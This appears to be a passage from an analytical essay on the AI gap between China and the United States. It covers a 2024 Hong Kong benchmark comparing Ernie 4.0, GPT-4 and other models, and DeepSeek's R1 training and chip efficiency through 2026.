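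The optimists also argued that China had been late to the mobile internet but had still built some of the best applications in the world. In an exchange translated by ChinaTalk, the computer scientist Li Hang expected this strength to carry over, since a general model will not always beat a small one built for a particular task. Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence warned against assuming that past success would repeat. He said that a general model absorbs applications, and that some companies go bankrupt each time OpenAI adds a feature. Zhang's argument is stronger for chatbots and writing tools, where a better model replaces the product, but Li's holds up better in factories and hospitals, where the application includes equipment and private records that OpenAI does not have.

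### A test of the gap in January 2024

On 17 October 2023, the day the new chip rules came out, Robin Li told an audience in Beijing that Baidu's Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4. He had it answer a series of questions on stage. According to *百度发布最新版文心一言* (Bloomberg, 2023), Baidu's shares fell about 1.5 percent that day.

Three researchers at the University of Hong Kong soon put the claim to a proper test. In *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024), they compared 14 models on more than 1,700 tasks, all in Chinese. The tasks fell into three groups:

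- **General language.** Over 200 open requests, many collected from ordinary users, covered writing, translation, conversation and role-play. At least three people with postgraduate degrees marked each answer on a seven-point scale. A further 80 questions tested reasoning.
- **School and university subjects.** The models answered over 1,300 multiple-choice questions. Many came from the 2023 school-leaving exams for 15-year-olds or from unpublished university papers, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training.
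- **Safety.** Over 200 harmful or manipulative requests tested whether a model would notice the danger and respond responsibly.

Nine specialists chose the weights for the overall score, which averaged 40.56, 32.22 and 27.22 percent.

| Model | Language | Subjects | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.0 (Baidu) | 80.03 | 73.07 | 68.25 | 74.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 82.59 | 67.82 | 67.25 | 73.66 |
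| Tongyi Qianwen 2 (Alibaba) | 75.22 | 77.19 | 64.64 | 72.97 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 80.60 | 65.79 | 59.00 | 69.95 |
| Spark 3.0 (iFlytek) | 72.61 | 66.67 | 66.61 | 69.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 72.96 | 33.17 | 62.72 | 57.35 |

Baidu came first, so Li's claim was not absurd on this evidence. But its 0.92-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo is too small to mean much, and 蒋 and colleagues put the top three in the same tier. The lead also depended on the subject questions, which added 1.69 points, while safety added 0.27 and general language took away 1.04. Some of the subject questions, especially in history, geography and philosophy, assumed a Chinese background. In university mathematics, where that matters least, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of every Chinese model.

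The American lead was clearest in role-play and simulated situations, which require a model to work out what a person wants and respond in character. All three OpenAI models, including the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, beat every Chinese model on these tasks, even in Chinese. But only Ernie and Tongyi Qianwen could write a poem to the strict metrical patterns of the Song dynasty.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's place in the ranking looks suspicious. It got only 26 percent of the secondary-school questions right, about what guessing would get on four-option questions, yet it got 41 percent of the harder university ones. A problem with the format seems more likely than a lack of knowledge. Seven Chinese models finished above it overall, and several of them would probably have finished below it if its secondary-school score had been normal.

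蒋 and colleagues also had a model do some of the judging. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on human preferences and had it compare over 19,000 pairs of answers, then turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated $d$ points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

GPT-4 Turbo was rated 1,391 and Ernie 1,040, which implies GPT-4 Turbo would win about 88 percent of the time, a result far from a narrow Baidu victory. But the judge model is not fully reliable. Its verdicts matched human preferences in roughly 70 percent of cases, and it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it was made from, above GPT-4. The researchers suspected that it still favoured its own style.

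The test left out programming, where American models were strong and which soon became one of the most valuable uses of AI. It also left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, which weren't available through the type of interface the researchers used. Berkeley researchers had shown in 2023 that models tuned to imitate ChatGPT could look nearly as good on some evaluations while knowing less and reasoning worse. This is another reason to be cautious about high marks for well-written answers.

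The result suggests that Baidu needed about seven months after GPT-4's release in March 2023 to reach a similar level in Chinese. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Baidu was probably over a year behind.

### DeepSeek and the gap in 2026

DeepSeek did the most to change opinions about the gap, though it was in neither the Hong Kong test nor the first wave of launches. Founded in 2023 by the owner of a Chinese hedge fund, it released its open-weight R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 scored 79.2 percent.

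DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. To train R1, DeepSeek had the model try each problem many times, checked the final answers automatically, and adjusted the parameters to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. In an early version, this process alone raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 71 percent.

DeepSeek's hardware makes it a good test of the 2023 forecasts. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip with the slowed links. Its engineers reserved part of each chip for handling communication and arranged the work so that data moved while the chips calculated. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is ten times GPT-3's total but about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which V3 clearly outperformed.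 DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

This lends support to Van's tolerance for somewhat inferior chips, the view that know-how spreads, and the prediction on 01.me that a Chinese OpenAI was already on its way. DeepSeek also fits the blog's argument about patient research, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for experiments from the hedge fund's profits and didn't have to meet a product department's demands. He said in July 2024 that nobody on the team behind the previous model had returned from abroad, which is evidence against a simple shortage of talent.

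The chip rules did have an effect. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia designed to fit a gap in the first rules, and the October 2023 rules closed that gap. Liang said in the same interview that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. When one company finds a more efficient method, competitors with more chips can use it too. In an early 2026 interview summarised by WaytoAGI, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka said that ideas move between companies as researchers change jobs, and that budget and hardware set companies apart.

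DeepSeek's release encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their models. In the same interview, Nathan Lambert compared this to ChatGPT's effect on American chatbots, and thought that Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had since done more impressive work. He also saw a commercial reason for openness, because American companies are reluctant to send their data to a Chinese service but can run a downloaded model on their own computers.

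Lambert said that by early 2026, many Chinese technology companies were releasing very strong open-weight models. 千龙网 reported that some participants at the Beijing Academy's conference that June put the gap between open-weight and closed models at only three to six months. The academy's president, Wang Zhongyuan, cautioned in response that model rankings were not entirely trustworthy.

That estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with the United States. It leaves out closed Chinese models, which could make China look further behind than it is. If it counts only publicly available models, it also leaves out the stronger ones that the leading American laboratories have not released, which makes China look closer than it is and is probably the larger error. The estimate also doesn't measure how many users a company has the chips to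 serve, and a shortage may hurt most there once the model is good enough.
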